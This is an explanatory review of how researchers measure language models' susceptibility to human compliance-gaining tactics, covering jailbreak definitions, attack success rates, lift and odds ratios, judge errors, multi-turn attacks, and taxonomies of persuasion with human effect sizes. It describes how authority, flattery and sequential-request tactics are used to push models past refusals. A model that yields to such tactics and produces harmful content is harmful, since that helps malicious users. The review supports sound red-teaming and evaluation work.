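# Testing language models with human compliance-gaining tactics: coverage and effect sizes

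## What does it mean to measure a model's susceptibility to compliance-gaining tactics?

Compliance gaining means getting someone to do or agree to a particular thing. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1960s, usually by giving one group of people a plain request and another group the same request with a tactic added, such as mentioning an expert who approves or asking for a smaller favour first. AI researchers now run the same kind of experiment on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, so researchers can test whether a tactic makes them comply more often. The experiments help researchers study whether the tactics that social scientists have classified expose failures that other tests don't reveal, and whether those tactics affect a model's compliance about as much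 as a person's.

### Compliance and persuasion

*Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) gives the standard definition of compliance, which is acquiescence to a request. The request may be implicit, as in a political advertisement that never asks for a vote, but the target recognises that someone is urging a response. Compliance doesn't require a change of belief. A man who signs a petition to get a canvasser off his doorstep has complied, though he may still think the petition is silly. Persuasion is a change of belief, and it can happen without compliance, as when a smoker accepts everything his doctor tells him but keeps smoking. *Compliance Gaining*, a textbook chapter by Gass and Seiter, suggests that "compliance seeking" would be a better name, which seems right because the term should also cover tactics that fail.

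*Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) covers only what people do, not what they say they would do, because the two can differ. A light touch on the arm makes people more likely to sign a stranger's petition, but when Dolinski asked his students to imagine the scene, they were sure the touch would make them refuse. The same caution applies to asking a chatbot whether flattery would sway it. To find out, an evaluator has to send the same request with and without the flattery and compare the replies.

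Separating compliance from belief is also convenient when testing language models. An evaluator can usually check whether a reply contains what the user asked for, even though philosophers disagree about whether a model believes anything.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and red teaming

A developer first trains a chat model to predict text, using a huge amount of human writing, and then trains it further on example conversations and people's ratings of its replies. This second stage teaches the model to be helpful and to decline certain requests, such as one for instructions to make a weapon. The model then tends to refuse these requests, but not always. Rewording a request can change the answer, and so can sending the same words again, because models normally choose their words partly at random.

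Most commercial developers add further layers of safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists the usual ones as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. It defines a jailbreak as any technique that gets past them. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly as a prompt that a user writes to get around safety constraints and bring out behaviour that the system otherwise restricts. A compliance-gaining tactic can be a jailbreak in either sense. But people also mention their job, say thank you, or ask a small question before a big one without intending an attack, so any effect these habits have on a model also occurs in ordinary conversations.

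Evaluators care about compliance-gaining tactics largely because anyone can use them. Many jailbreaks take some technical knowledge, or at least a search for someone else's method. But everyone already knows how to cite an authority or ask for a little before asking for a lot, and Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, conclude from their experiments that such tactics are enough to improve a malicious user's odds. How much they help will depend on the model. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of using its automated toolkit to find a reusable jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more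 than $14,000. Those attacks were not specifically social tactics, but differences that large are a reason not to generalize about the susceptibility of "language models".

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. It began as a qualitative exercise, and for some purposes it still is one, since a single bad reply is enough to show that the system can produce it. But red teams increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge decides have elicited the unwanted behaviour. The judge may be a person, but because there can be thousands of replies to read, it is usually another language model following written instructions.

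### From a success rate to an effect

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator sends a model 100 requests it should refuse, each with a tactic attached. The model complies with 45, an attack success rate of 45%. This figure is nearly useless as a measure of the tactic's effect because it doesn't show how many requests the model would have granted without the tactic. So the evaluator also sends each request as a cold ask, meaning without the tactic and as the first message of a new conversation, and the model complies with 30.

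| | Complied | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tactic | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Cold ask | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Real baselines can be this high. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. The older models in that study complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack, partly because many of the prompts were harmless, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A tactic with no effect could therefore have had a measured success rate of 50% on that set.

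The simplest repair is subtraction. Lift is the compliance rate with the tactic minus the rate without it, here 45 − 30 = 15 percentage points. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, does the same sum under the name "Resilience Gap": a model that gives safe replies 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 points. Across the 39 text models in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, the average drop was 19.81 points. (That pools many kinds of attack, so it is not the lift of any one tactic.)

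The odds ratio compares odds instead of percentages. The odds of compliance are the number of times the model complied divided by the number of times it refused. They are 45/55, or 0.82, with the tactic and 30/70, or 0.43, with the cold ask. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.91. A tactic with no effect would have an odds ratio of 1.

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. For a two-by-two table, multiply the two cells that fit the idea that the tactic works (complied with it, refused without it), subtract the product of the other two cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

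$$r = \frac{45 \times 70 - 55 \times 30}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 75 \times 125}} = \frac{1500}{9682} \approx 0.155$$

An r of 0.155 sounds feeble next to "15 points" or "nearly double the odds", yet all three describe the same 200 replies. They also part ways when the baseline changes:

| Cold ask | With the tactic | Lift (points) | Odds ratio | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 15 | 1.91 | 0.155 |
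| 1% | 16% | 15 | 18.9 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.9 | 1.91 | 0.04 |

So two studies can find the same odds ratio but lifts that differ by a factor of more than fifteen, merely because one tested a model that almost always refuses. The correlation also depends on how many trials fall in each row. With the same compliance rates of 30% and 45%, but nine requests without a tactic for every one with a tactic, r drops to about 0.10.

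Comparing models with people requires these conversions, because studies of people often report r or odds ratios, while experiments on models tend to report percentages. For the tactic of following a refused large request with a smaller one, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites syntheses of human experiments that report an r of roughly 0.07 to 0.15, and another that reports an odds ratio of 1.46. An odds ratio of 1.46 would raise the invented model's compliance from 30% to about 38%.

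### What else can produce a difference

If a model complies more often with a prompt that uses a tactic than with a direct request, the tactic didn't necessarily cause the increase. The prompt with the tactic is probably longer, and it may supply a setting, such as a chemistry class, that makes the request look more innocent. A matched control can separate these effects, because it is similar to the test prompt in length, tone and context but leaves out the tactic. For example, if the model complies with 30% of direct requests, 40% of matched controls and 45% of prompts with the tactic, then the tactic accounts for 5 points of the 15-point increase, and length, tone and context account for the other 10.

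Psychologists faced this problem from the start. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested foot-in-the-door, the tactic of getting a small request granted before making a larger one. They telephoned housewives and asked each to let several men into her home to list and classify her household products. As Dolinski recounts, about 22% of those who received only this request agreed, against 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days before. Some of this 31-point difference may have come from women feeling that they knew the caller, so the researchers added a group whom they had telephoned earlier without asking for anything, and 28% of those women agreed. In another group, who had agreed to the short interview but never gave it, 33% agreed. The difference between the women who gave the interview and those who had only received an earlier call is 25 points, which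 is still large, so familiarity can't explain most of the effect.

Repeated tries can also make a tactic look effective. If the invented model has a 30% chance of granting any given request each time, asking twice succeeds at least once in 51% of cases (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), which is more than the tactic achieves in one try. This assumes that every request has the same chance. If the model always grants 30 of the requests and never grants the other 70, asking again gains nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, 50 times with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different judges, but it suggests that the jailbreak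 added little beyond the effect of repeated tries.

Errors by the judge that labels the replies can also shrink the measured effect. MLCommons published error rates of 17.1% "false safe" and 29.7% "false unsafe" for its version 0.5 judge. Suppose these are the shares of truly harmful and truly harmless replies that it mislabels, and that it scores the invented model's 200 replies. After a cold ask, it would correctly flag about 25 of the 30 real compliances and wrongly flag about 21 of the 70 refusals, for a measured compliance rate of 46%. With the tactic, the measured rate would be 54%. The true lift of 15 percentage points would shrink to 8, and the odds ratio would fall from 1.91 to 1.38.

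That shrinkage is predictable, and an evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for it. Errors that differ between the two conditions are worse. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the judge's labels give failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Similarly, a tactic that only made replies longer or more roundabout could raise the measured compliance rate without making the model more compliant.

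### One message or several

Many tactics fit into a single message, in which the user cites an authority, claims that everyone does it, or compliments the model, and then makes the request. Dolinski calls techniques "sequential" when a different request comes before the one that matters. Foot-in-the-door requires the target to grant a small request first, while door-in-the-face requires the target to refuse a large one. An experimenter can describe this history in a single message, but the model then reads about granting or refusing a request without having done so, which may not be equivalent.

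Results from single messages are a poor guide to longer conversations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a security vendor's report from 2026, compared 15 models under single-turn and multi-turn attack. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. None of these differences is a lift in the sense above, since both figures for each model are rates under attack. A longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances, so some of the increase may come from repetition alone. Still, many of the standard testing tools don't cover conversations at all. Maple and colleagues deliberately leave gradual trust-building and staged escalation out of their scheme because an attacker who adapts to each reply makes labelling and controlled testing much harder.

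### Coverage and size of effect

Coverage is the share of a model's distinct failures that a test set finds. Nobody has a full list of any model's failures, so evaluators can only check whether one test set finds failures that another misses. That comparison is hard to interpret when a test set is an ad hoc jailbreak list, a collection of tricks that people gathered because they worked. Maple and colleagues point out that well-publicised styles take up much of such lists, and that when a model's score improves, users can't tell whether the model got better or the list changed. A taxonomy, which sorts tactics by a stated method and defines each class, at least gives evaluators something to sample from. However, a taxonomy of human tactics may not be the right one for a model. Writing a request in an encoded form, for example, has got past models' safeguards but would never persuade a person.

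A large lift does not imply good coverage. In the invented example, the 45 requests that the model granted under the tactic might be the original 30 plus 15 new ones. They might instead be 45 requests that it had refused without the tactic, if the tactic also made it refuse all of the original 30. The lift is 15 points in both cases, but the tactic has exposed 15 new failures in the first and 45 in the second. If the 15 new requests are rewordings of a single request, the tactic has arguably exposed only one new failure.

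Good coverage also does not imply a large effect. A tester who tries 40 tactics 500 times each, and counts a failure as found after one bad reply, may produce a long and useful list of failures even if every tactic on it has a lift near zero.

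## Which taxonomies of human tactics exist, and what about them has been validated?

An evaluator who wants to sample tactics from a taxonomy has many to choose from. Sociologists, psychologists and communication researchers have been publishing them for decades, and often describe them as validated. That word can stand for any of three claims:

- Structure: the categories are distinct, and people who code the same message independently put it in the same category.
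- Use: people really do use these tactics when they want something.
- Effect: a request with the tactic wins more compliance than the same request without it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A survey might show that most car dealers flatter their customers without showing that flattery sells cars. In tests of language models, evidence about structure matters most for coverage, because someone who samples from overlapping categories will test some tactics twice and may not notice which ones are missing. Evidence about effect matters for comparisons with people, because a model's lift means little as a comparison unless someone has also measured the human lift.

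### Sixteen tactics from theory

Many later lists of strategies borrow from the one that two sociologists, Marwell and Schmitt (1967), drew up in *Compliance-Gaining Behavior*. They aimed for a preliminary set broad enough to cover most of what people do to get their way. They worked mainly from theory, particularly John French and Bertram Raven's 1959 account of the sources of social power, such as the ability to reward, to punish or to speak as an expert.

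| Tactic | What the persuader does |
|---|---|
| Promise | Offers a reward for complying |
| Threat | Threatens a punishment for refusing |
| Positive expertise | Predicts that complying will turn out well, in the nature of things |
| Negative expertise | Predicts that refusing will turn out badly, in the nature of things |
| Liking | Acts friendly and helpful first, to put the other person in a good mood |
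| Pre-giving | Gives a reward before asking |
| Aversive stimulation | Keeps punishing the other person until they comply |
| Debt | Points to past favours that the other person owes for |
| Moral appeal | Calls it immoral to refuse |
| Positive self-feeling | Tells the other person they will feel better about themselves if they comply |
| Negative self-feeling | Tells them they will feel worse about themselves if they don't |
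| Positive altercasting | Claims that a good person would comply |
| Negative altercasting | Claims that only a bad person would refuse |
| Altruism | Pleads great need and asks for compliance as a kindness |
| Positive esteem | Claims that people they value will think better of them for complying |
| Negative esteem | Claims that people they value will think worse of them for refusing |

Ten of the sixteen tactics form five pairs, each a positive and a negative version of the same idea (promise and threat, for example), so the list contains fewer than sixteen distinct ideas.

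In a second paper that year, Marwell and Schmitt asked 608 undergraduates how likely they would be to use each tactic. The questionnaire described four imaginary situations, such as a father trying to get his son to do his homework, with one message per tactic in each, 64 in all. Marwell and Schmitt then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They settled on five groups: rewarding activity, punishing activity, expertise, activation of personal commitments and activation of impersonal commitments. Further analysis reduced these to two, positive and negative messages.

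The five factors come from ratings of use, which group two tactics together when the same people are willing to use both. *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection* (Boster, 1977) argued that it is a mistake to read these factors as five types of tactic, and that Marwell and Schmitt had made this mistake themselves. Someone who would threaten a roommate might also be willing to nag, but that doesn't make a threat a kind of nagging. Whether one category belongs inside another depends on what the messages mean, and a survey of who would send them doesn't measure that.

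Boster also doubted that there were five of anything. In his model, each message has a value A for how pleasantly the persuader expects the listener to take it, and each persuader has an ethical threshold T, the least pleasant message they are willing to use. Persuaders can't judge A exactly, because messages are ambiguous and listeners differ. If their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that a given person uses a given message is

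$$P(\text{use}) = \Phi(A - T)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Imagine a ruthless persuader with a threshold of −1, an ordinary one at 0 and a scrupulous one at 1:

| Message | Ruthless | Ordinary | Scrupulous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasant (A = 2) | 99.9% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Very unpleasant (A = −2) | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Ratings of the pleasant message mostly separate the scrupulous persuader from the other two, and ratings of the unpleasant message mostly separate out the ruthless one. The two sets of ratings therefore correlate only weakly, and a factor analysis will find at least two factors even though a single trait produced all the ratings. Boster reanalysed Marwell and Schmitt's data and those from a later 168-person study that had found eight factors, and concluded that one dimension fitted both datasets.

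The list does better as a description of what people might say. Three later studies applied it to 11 new situations, and the researchers could write a suitable message for every tactic in each one. Boster also found that messages for the same tactic had similar rates of use, except those for promise, threat and altruism. So the categories give some information about people's choices, at least when the messages are written.

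But nearly all of this work was done on paper. Dillard and Burgoon's *Situational Influences on the Selection of Compliance-Gaining Messages* (1985) describes the imaginary situation as the field's typical method. They used it and also asked people to recall a real attempt at persuasion, and found few and small effects of the situation with either method. A remembered attempt is still a self-report, though. In 1988 Brant Burleson and colleagues published seven studies and argued that people's ratings were partly an artefact of how socially desirable each message sounded, which Boster and two co-authors disputed. Researchers also hadn't agreed on how many things the ratings measured. Dillard's *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection*, also from 1988, lists three approaches then in use: treating each item separately, combining the items into groups, and adding them all into one score.

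### Lists collected from people

Researchers can also build a taxonomy by collecting the messages that people produce. Richard Wiseman and William Schenck-Hamlin tested a list made this way in *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981), and argued that it was more valid and reliable than the alternatives. Their list included strategies that Marwell and Schmitt had left out, such as hinting, deceit and simply asking. Simply asking is awkward to count as a tactic in an experiment, because the plain request is the control.

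Multidimensional scaling turns judgements of similarity into a map that places messages closer together the more alike people find them. If the messages for one strategy form a separate clump, people can tell that strategy from the others. This is better evidence of structure than a factor analysis of use, because the judgements are about the messages themselves. But the map may differ between situations. In similar research, people wrote and sorted messages for three situations, and the researchers found groups that they called direct-rational, manipulation, exchange and threat. In a negotiation, claims of expertise also formed a group.

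Around 1980, David Kipnis and colleagues did something similar for the workplace, asking 165 people to write a paragraph about how they got their way with a boss, a co-worker or a subordinate. They found 370 tactics in the answers, sorted them into 14 categories and wrote a questionnaire about how often people used them. Factor analysis of the replies gave eight scales: assertiveness, ingratiation, rationality, sanctions, exchange, appeals to higher-ups, blocking (such as threatening to stop working with someone) and coalitions. Because these scales come from ratings of use, Boster's objection applies to them too.

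Gary Yukl's questionnaire instead asks the people being persuaded, who have less reason to make the persuader look good. Researchers have mostly used it to study nine tactics, ranging from rational persuasion and consultation to coalitions and pressure. *Power and Influence in Leadership* (Yukl, 2013) addresses a narrow setting, in which leaders try to get people to carry out requests, support proposals and implement decisions, usually within a relationship that will last for years. A chatbot has no such relationship with a new user, so some tactics, such as forming a coalition of colleagues, are a poor fit for chatbot conversations.

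Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who ran compliance experiments, spent nearly three years among salespeople, fund-raisers, recruiters and advertisers to see which techniques they used most often and most effectively. In his 1984 book *Influence* he grouped these techniques under six principles:

- Reciprocity: people feel that they have to repay a debt.
- Commitment and consistency: people feel bound by what they have already said or done.
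- Social proof: people follow what others do.
- Liking: people say yes to those they like or resemble.
- Authority: people defer to those in authority.
- Scarcity: people want what is rare or about to run out.

He added a seventh, unity, in 2016. He argued that people comply more readily with someone who shares an identity with them, such as a relative or a compatriot.

Cialdini's fieldwork is good evidence that people use the techniques he describes, and perhaps weak evidence that the techniques work, since a salesperson whose techniques didn't work would probably lose the job. But his principles are explanations of why people comply, not tactics like those on Marwell and Schmitt's list, and one technique can have several explanations. Someone who brings a customer a coffee before asking for a signature may be making the customer feel indebted, or may just be making himself likeable. An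 experiment could show that the coffee works without showing which principle explains it.

### Overlap, and O'Keefe's alternative

By the 1990s there were many lists of compliance-gaining strategies. Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole gathered more than 820 strategies from the academic literature and reduced them to 64, according to *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies*, a page on the persuasion website Changing Minds. In their 1994 article, subtitled "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion", they complained that existing schemes didn't sort messages into clear and separate classes.

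Boster had already noticed an example in Marwell and Schmitt's list, in which a father tells his son that his friends would be proud of him if he did well in maths. This is positive esteem, since people the son values will think better of him. It's also positive expertise, since the father is predicting a good result that he won't supply himself. Two coders could choose different labels and both be right by the definitions. An evaluator who used this message to test both categories would report results for two tactics after testing only one.

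Better definitions could fix that case, but part of the problem is that the list mixes different kinds of distinction. A promise is something the persuader says, liking is a way of behaving to produce a mood, and aversive stimulation is conduct that needn't involve words. A friendly message that offers a reward and mentions an old favour belongs under liking, promise and debt at once. Kellermann and Cole's list of 64 strategies is more complete than earlier lists, but that doesn't mean its categories are more distinct. There is some evidence that people use these strategies. *Persuasion strategies for litigators and negotiators*, a study from the University of Texas, compared how often seven of Kellermann's 64 strategies appeared in negotiation and litigation cases. "This Is The Way Things Are" was more common in litigation and "Cooperation" in negotiation, with no significant difference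 for the other five.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, proposed in 1994 that the field stop sorting whole messages into strategies and describe their features instead. A coder who reads the father's message would record three things about it: it mentions a benefit of complying, the benefit is other people's approval, and the father doesn't provide the benefit himself. A message saying that hard work leads to an exciting job shares the first and third features but not the second. An offer of five dollars for finished homework shares only the first. Overlap between strategies doesn't matter under this approach, because the coder doesn't have to assign each message to one.

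A researcher should also be able to find the features in the message without looking at its effects, as O'Keefe (2003) later argued in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*. Some researchers define a strong fear appeal as a message that frightens people a lot. If strong fear appeals then prove persuasive, they have learned only that frightened people are easier to persuade, and they can't tell anyone how to write such a message. O'Keefe makes the same objection to defining vivid messages as those that people find vivid, and strong arguments as those that people respond to favourably.

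This advice is even more useful for experiments on language models. If a guilt appeal is defined as a message that mentions harm to others and holds the recipient responsible for it, anyone can check whether a prompt contains one. If it is defined as a message that makes the recipient feel guilty, evaluators must first decide whether models feel guilt. O'Keefe also points out that researchers who vary the length of a message can count the words and don't need to ask participants whether it seemed long. Similarly, an evaluator who adds an expert's endorsement to a prompt can confirm it is there by reading the prompt, though asking the model whether it noticed the expert might help explain a result.

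In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) put much of this into practice with software that scores English text on 55 features in 15 groups. Most of the scores depend on how often words from a fixed list appear. Two matches per 100 tokens (roughly, words) give a score of about 0.63 out of 1, and each further match adds less. The same text always gets the same score, so coders can't disagree, but the word list may still fail to capture the intended idea. To check this, they showed annotators pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring texts, without the scores, and asked which had more of the quality in question. They also found that the features help to predict persuasion-related outcomes in four public datasets of argumentative writing, but those outcomes mostly concern opinions and arguments, not whether anyone granted a request.

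Features of a single text also can't capture a tactic that depends on earlier events, such as foot-in-the-door. *Persuasion Index* cites research on that tactic to support a group of features called Commitment, but those features measure signs of the writer's own resolve and investment. A feature-based test of foot-in-the-door would also need to include the target's earlier reply as a feature.

### Merged codebooks

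Recent work has mostly combined the old lists instead of replacing them. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) wanted to label every persuasive turn in 1,017 online conversations in which one person asked another to donate some of their earnings to Save the Children. They compiled 45 candidate strategies from Cialdini, from Marwell and Schmitt, and from research on fear appeals, framing and emotional manipulation. A pilot showed that several strategies were hard to tell apart, including moral appeals and appeals to values, so they merged and revised the list to 41 strategies in 11 categories.

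The merging left overlapping strategies in the final list. Moral Appeal and Appeal to Values are still separate entries, and the main annotator, the language model Qwen3:30b, used them almost equally often (521 and 543 times). The list also includes all five of Marwell and Schmitt's factors as strategies, alongside some of the tactics they had grouped under those factors. A promise could therefore be labelled either Promise or Rewarding Activity. In 10,600 turns, the model never used Promise, Punishing Activity, Activation of Impersonal Commitment, Overloading or Confusion Induction.

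Petrova and colleagues had two other models label the same turns. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the 41 strategies, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of models, and all three models chose the same label for only 34% of turns. For the 11 broader categories, all three agreed on 47.5% of turns. An expert accepted 84 of 100 labels, but the expert saw the model's choice first, which makes agreement easier. Most of the 16 disputed labels involved similar strategies, such as Emotional Appeal and Empathy Appeal.

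Low agreement between models makes it unclear which messages a result describes. Qwen3:30b labeled 104 of the conversations as containing guilt induction, while the other two models labeled 35 and 36, and all three agreed on 16. An effect of "guilt" reported from data like these could be the effect of any of several rather different sets of messages.

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, built a taxonomy for conversation in general. They thought Marwell and Schmitt's list depended too much on context, and that a recent 40-technique list for persuading language models suited prompts better than dialogue. From 34 articles they extracted seven strategies, such as appeals to logic and pressure, containing 42 techniques. Two members of the team coded 12 transcripts and agreed almost perfectly (intraclass correlation 0.97). But they coded only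 the seven strategies, and it's much easier to agree that a remark is an appeal to emotion than on which of nine emotional techniques it is. In a pilot, some participants didn't understand the techniques "concede argument" and "withdraw claim", so Muir and colleagues left them out of the main survey, though both remain in the taxonomy.

The 164 people in that survey saw one group of techniques as persuasive and fairly harmless, and another as manipulative, coercive and harmful. This resembles the split between positive and negative messages in the 1967 data, and workplace researchers often divide tactics into "soft" and "hard" along similar lines. People seem to sort tactics largely by how unpleasant they are, which may be a poor guide to which ones would work on a language model. An evaluator therefore takes a risk by testing one pleasant tactic and one unpleasant one and assuming that the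 others in each group will behave alike.

### Evidence that the tactics work

| Taxonomy | Structure | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marwell and Schmitt's 16 tactics | Weak: some categories overlap, and the factors describe users | Moderate: mostly ratings of imaginary situations | None from the original study |
| The 1981 inductive set | Moderate: a map of perceived similarity | Moderate: a list drawn from people's own messages | None |
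| Kipnis's eight scales | Moderate: factor analysis of use | Good within workplaces | None from the scales alone |
| Yukl's nine tactics | Moderate: a questionnaire with separate scales | Good within workplaces | Mostly correlations |
| Cialdini's seven principles | Weak: one technique can fit several | Good: years of observation | Good for some techniques, less so for the principles |
| Kellermann and Cole's 64 strategies | Unclear | Limited: counts for seven | None |
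| Gong and colleagues' 55 features | Good for repeatability | Not the purpose | Prediction of persuasion, not compliance |
| Muir and colleagues' 42 techniques | Good for the seven strategies, untested for the techniques | Moderate: a list drawn from 34 articles | Opinions only |
| Petrova and colleagues' 41 strategies | Weak to moderate | 36 seen at least once | Correlations only |

The last column contains little, but experimenters have repeatedly tested a handful of techniques that the broad lists mostly leave out. Freedman and Fraser published their foot-in-the-door experiments in 1966, a year before Marwell and Schmitt's list, yet none of the list's 16 tactics matches the technique they tested. Muir and colleagues' taxonomy, published nearly sixty years later, has no separate entry for it or for door-in-the-face. Other well-tested techniques include improving an offer before the other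 person has replied and reminding people that they are free to refuse. Each technique has its own experiments, and most have their own meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

The broad taxonomies mainly have evidence of use and structure, while a few narrow techniques have evidence of effect. Cialdini's list comes closest to having both because he drew on experiments from the beginning. Researchers have also run many experiments on fear and guilt, which appear in several of the broad lists, but they generally used their own definitions and weren't testing a taxonomy category by category. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result for "guilt appeals" applies to the guilt category in a particular codebook.

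Part of the reason is probably the effort involved. One questionnaire can cover 64 messages in an afternoon, whereas an experiment on a single tactic needs a believable request, a control group and often hundreds of people. Testing manipulation and coercion on people also raises ethical concerns, so Muir and colleagues asked people how effective each technique would be instead of measuring it. Participants gave their highest average rating to being friendly and helpful (4.23 out of 7), and gave threats 2.70. Muir and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived and actual effectiveness in changing attitudes. Predictions of behaviour may be less accurate, judging by Dolinski's students and the touch on the arm.

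Petrova and colleagues come closest to checking a whole codebook against real decisions, because they know who donated. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant association between any of the 11 categories and donating. Among individual strategies, 72% of people donated in conversations with an appeal to reciprocity, compared with 52% in conversations without one. For guilt induction, the figures were 33% and 56%. This doesn't show that guilt backfires, because some persuaders may have turned to it when they were already losing. Consistent with that explanation, 46% of people donated when the first guilt appeal came early in the conversation, but only 16% did when it came late. Similarly, the reciprocity figure may be high because some persuaders offered to match a donation only after the other person had shown interest.

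Observing ordinary conversations also provides hardly any data on the harsher tactics. Only 22 of the 41 strategies appeared in at least 20 conversations, the minimum for Petrova and colleagues' tests, and the main annotator found just five threats in the whole collection. An experiment could supply more data, but few ethics committees would let researchers threaten people to get donations. Evaluators can threaten a language model as many times as they need to, so for tactics like these they may have a precise lift for the model and no human figure to compare it with.

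## How strongly do the tactics work on people?

Psychologists have pooled estimates for a small group of techniques, most of which use either two requests in a row or a few added words. The effects are usually real but small, with correlations between about 0.1 and 0.3. The 15-point increase in the invented example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15.

### Foot-in-the-door

Freedman and Fraser published the telephone experiment, which found a 31-point difference, in 1966 along with a second experiment that asked homeowners to accept a large road-safety billboard in their front yards. Dolinski reports that 16.7% of people who received only this request agreed. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked some of the other homeowners to display a small sign about safe driving, and 76% of them accepted the billboard. For three more groups, the small request differed in form (a petition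 instead of a sign), in topic (keeping California beautiful), or in both. Between 47% and 48% of each of these groups accepted the billboard, so the tactic worked even when the two requests had little in common.

Later experiments have mostly found much smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the research and found an r of 0.17, which they considered small "even under optimal conditions". *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports replications of the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the procedure worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance in general also fell over the decade. According to the same paper, no later study has matched the size of the 1966 effect.

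The usual explanation is self-perception. People partly learn what they are like by watching what they do, so someone who does a small favour for no obvious outside reason may decide that they are helpful and act accordingly. If this is right, supplying an outside reason should spoil the effect. Dolinski describes a 1979 test in which Miron Zuckerman and colleagues asked people for a five-minute telephone discussion and, two days later, a 25-minute interview. Of the people who took part in the discussion unpaid, 64% agreed to the interview, compared with 33% of those paid $1.50 for the discussion and 45% of those who received only the interview request. Dillard and colleagues also found that the technique depends on whether the first request comes with an incentive.

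But when Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured self-perception directly, the results didn't match the theory. A small favour made people rate themselves as more altruistic on average and made them more likely to grant the next request, but those who now saw themselves as altruists were no more compliant than the control group. Dolinski also points out that people grant and refuse many requests over two weeks, so it's unclear why one small favour for an experimenter should outweigh all the others. He suggests that people think about the favour only when they have to decide whether to grant the larger request.

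Another possibility is that people like to be consistent. In 1995 Cialdini and two colleagues measured this preference with a questionnaire and then asked people to answer a 50-item survey. Among those who cared a lot about consistency, 66% agreed if they had first answered three quick questions, compared with 50% otherwise. Among those who cared less, 68% agreed after the quick questions and 71% agreed without them. So an average effect may combine a fairly large effect on some people with none on others.

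Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that several processes operate at once: self-perception, consistency, commitment, conformity, people's explanations of why they complied, and reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing. This account explains why the technique sometimes fails or backfires, since reactance can outweigh the other processes. But a theory with six processes, at least one of which works against the rest, can fit almost any result unless it specifies in advance which will be strongest.

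Timing seems to be one factor in whether the foot-in-the-door tactic, a small request followed by a larger one, raises compliance. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or a different one make the larger request, either immediately or two days later. Compliance was higher than in a control group in three of the four combinations, but lower when the same person asked again immediately. In *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) also cite evidence that too short a delay produces resistance.

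This complicates comparisons between people and chatbots, because a typical chat has one requester and no delay. But the evidence is mixed. In 1978, Peter Reingen got more donations for a heart-disease charity by first asking a few survey questions about it in the same conversation, and Dillard and colleagues found no overall relationship between the delay and the effect.

### Door-in-the-face

In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 16.7% agreed. They first asked another group to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. When those students refused, the researchers asked about the zoo trip instead, and 50.0% agreed. A third group heard both requests together and could choose either, and 25.0% chose the zoo. This group could also compare the two requests, so the contrast between them can explain only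 a small part of the effect. In another experiment, a third of people agreed to a zoo trip whether the researchers asked only about the zoo or first asked for an equally long museum trip, so asking twice was not enough to raise agreement.

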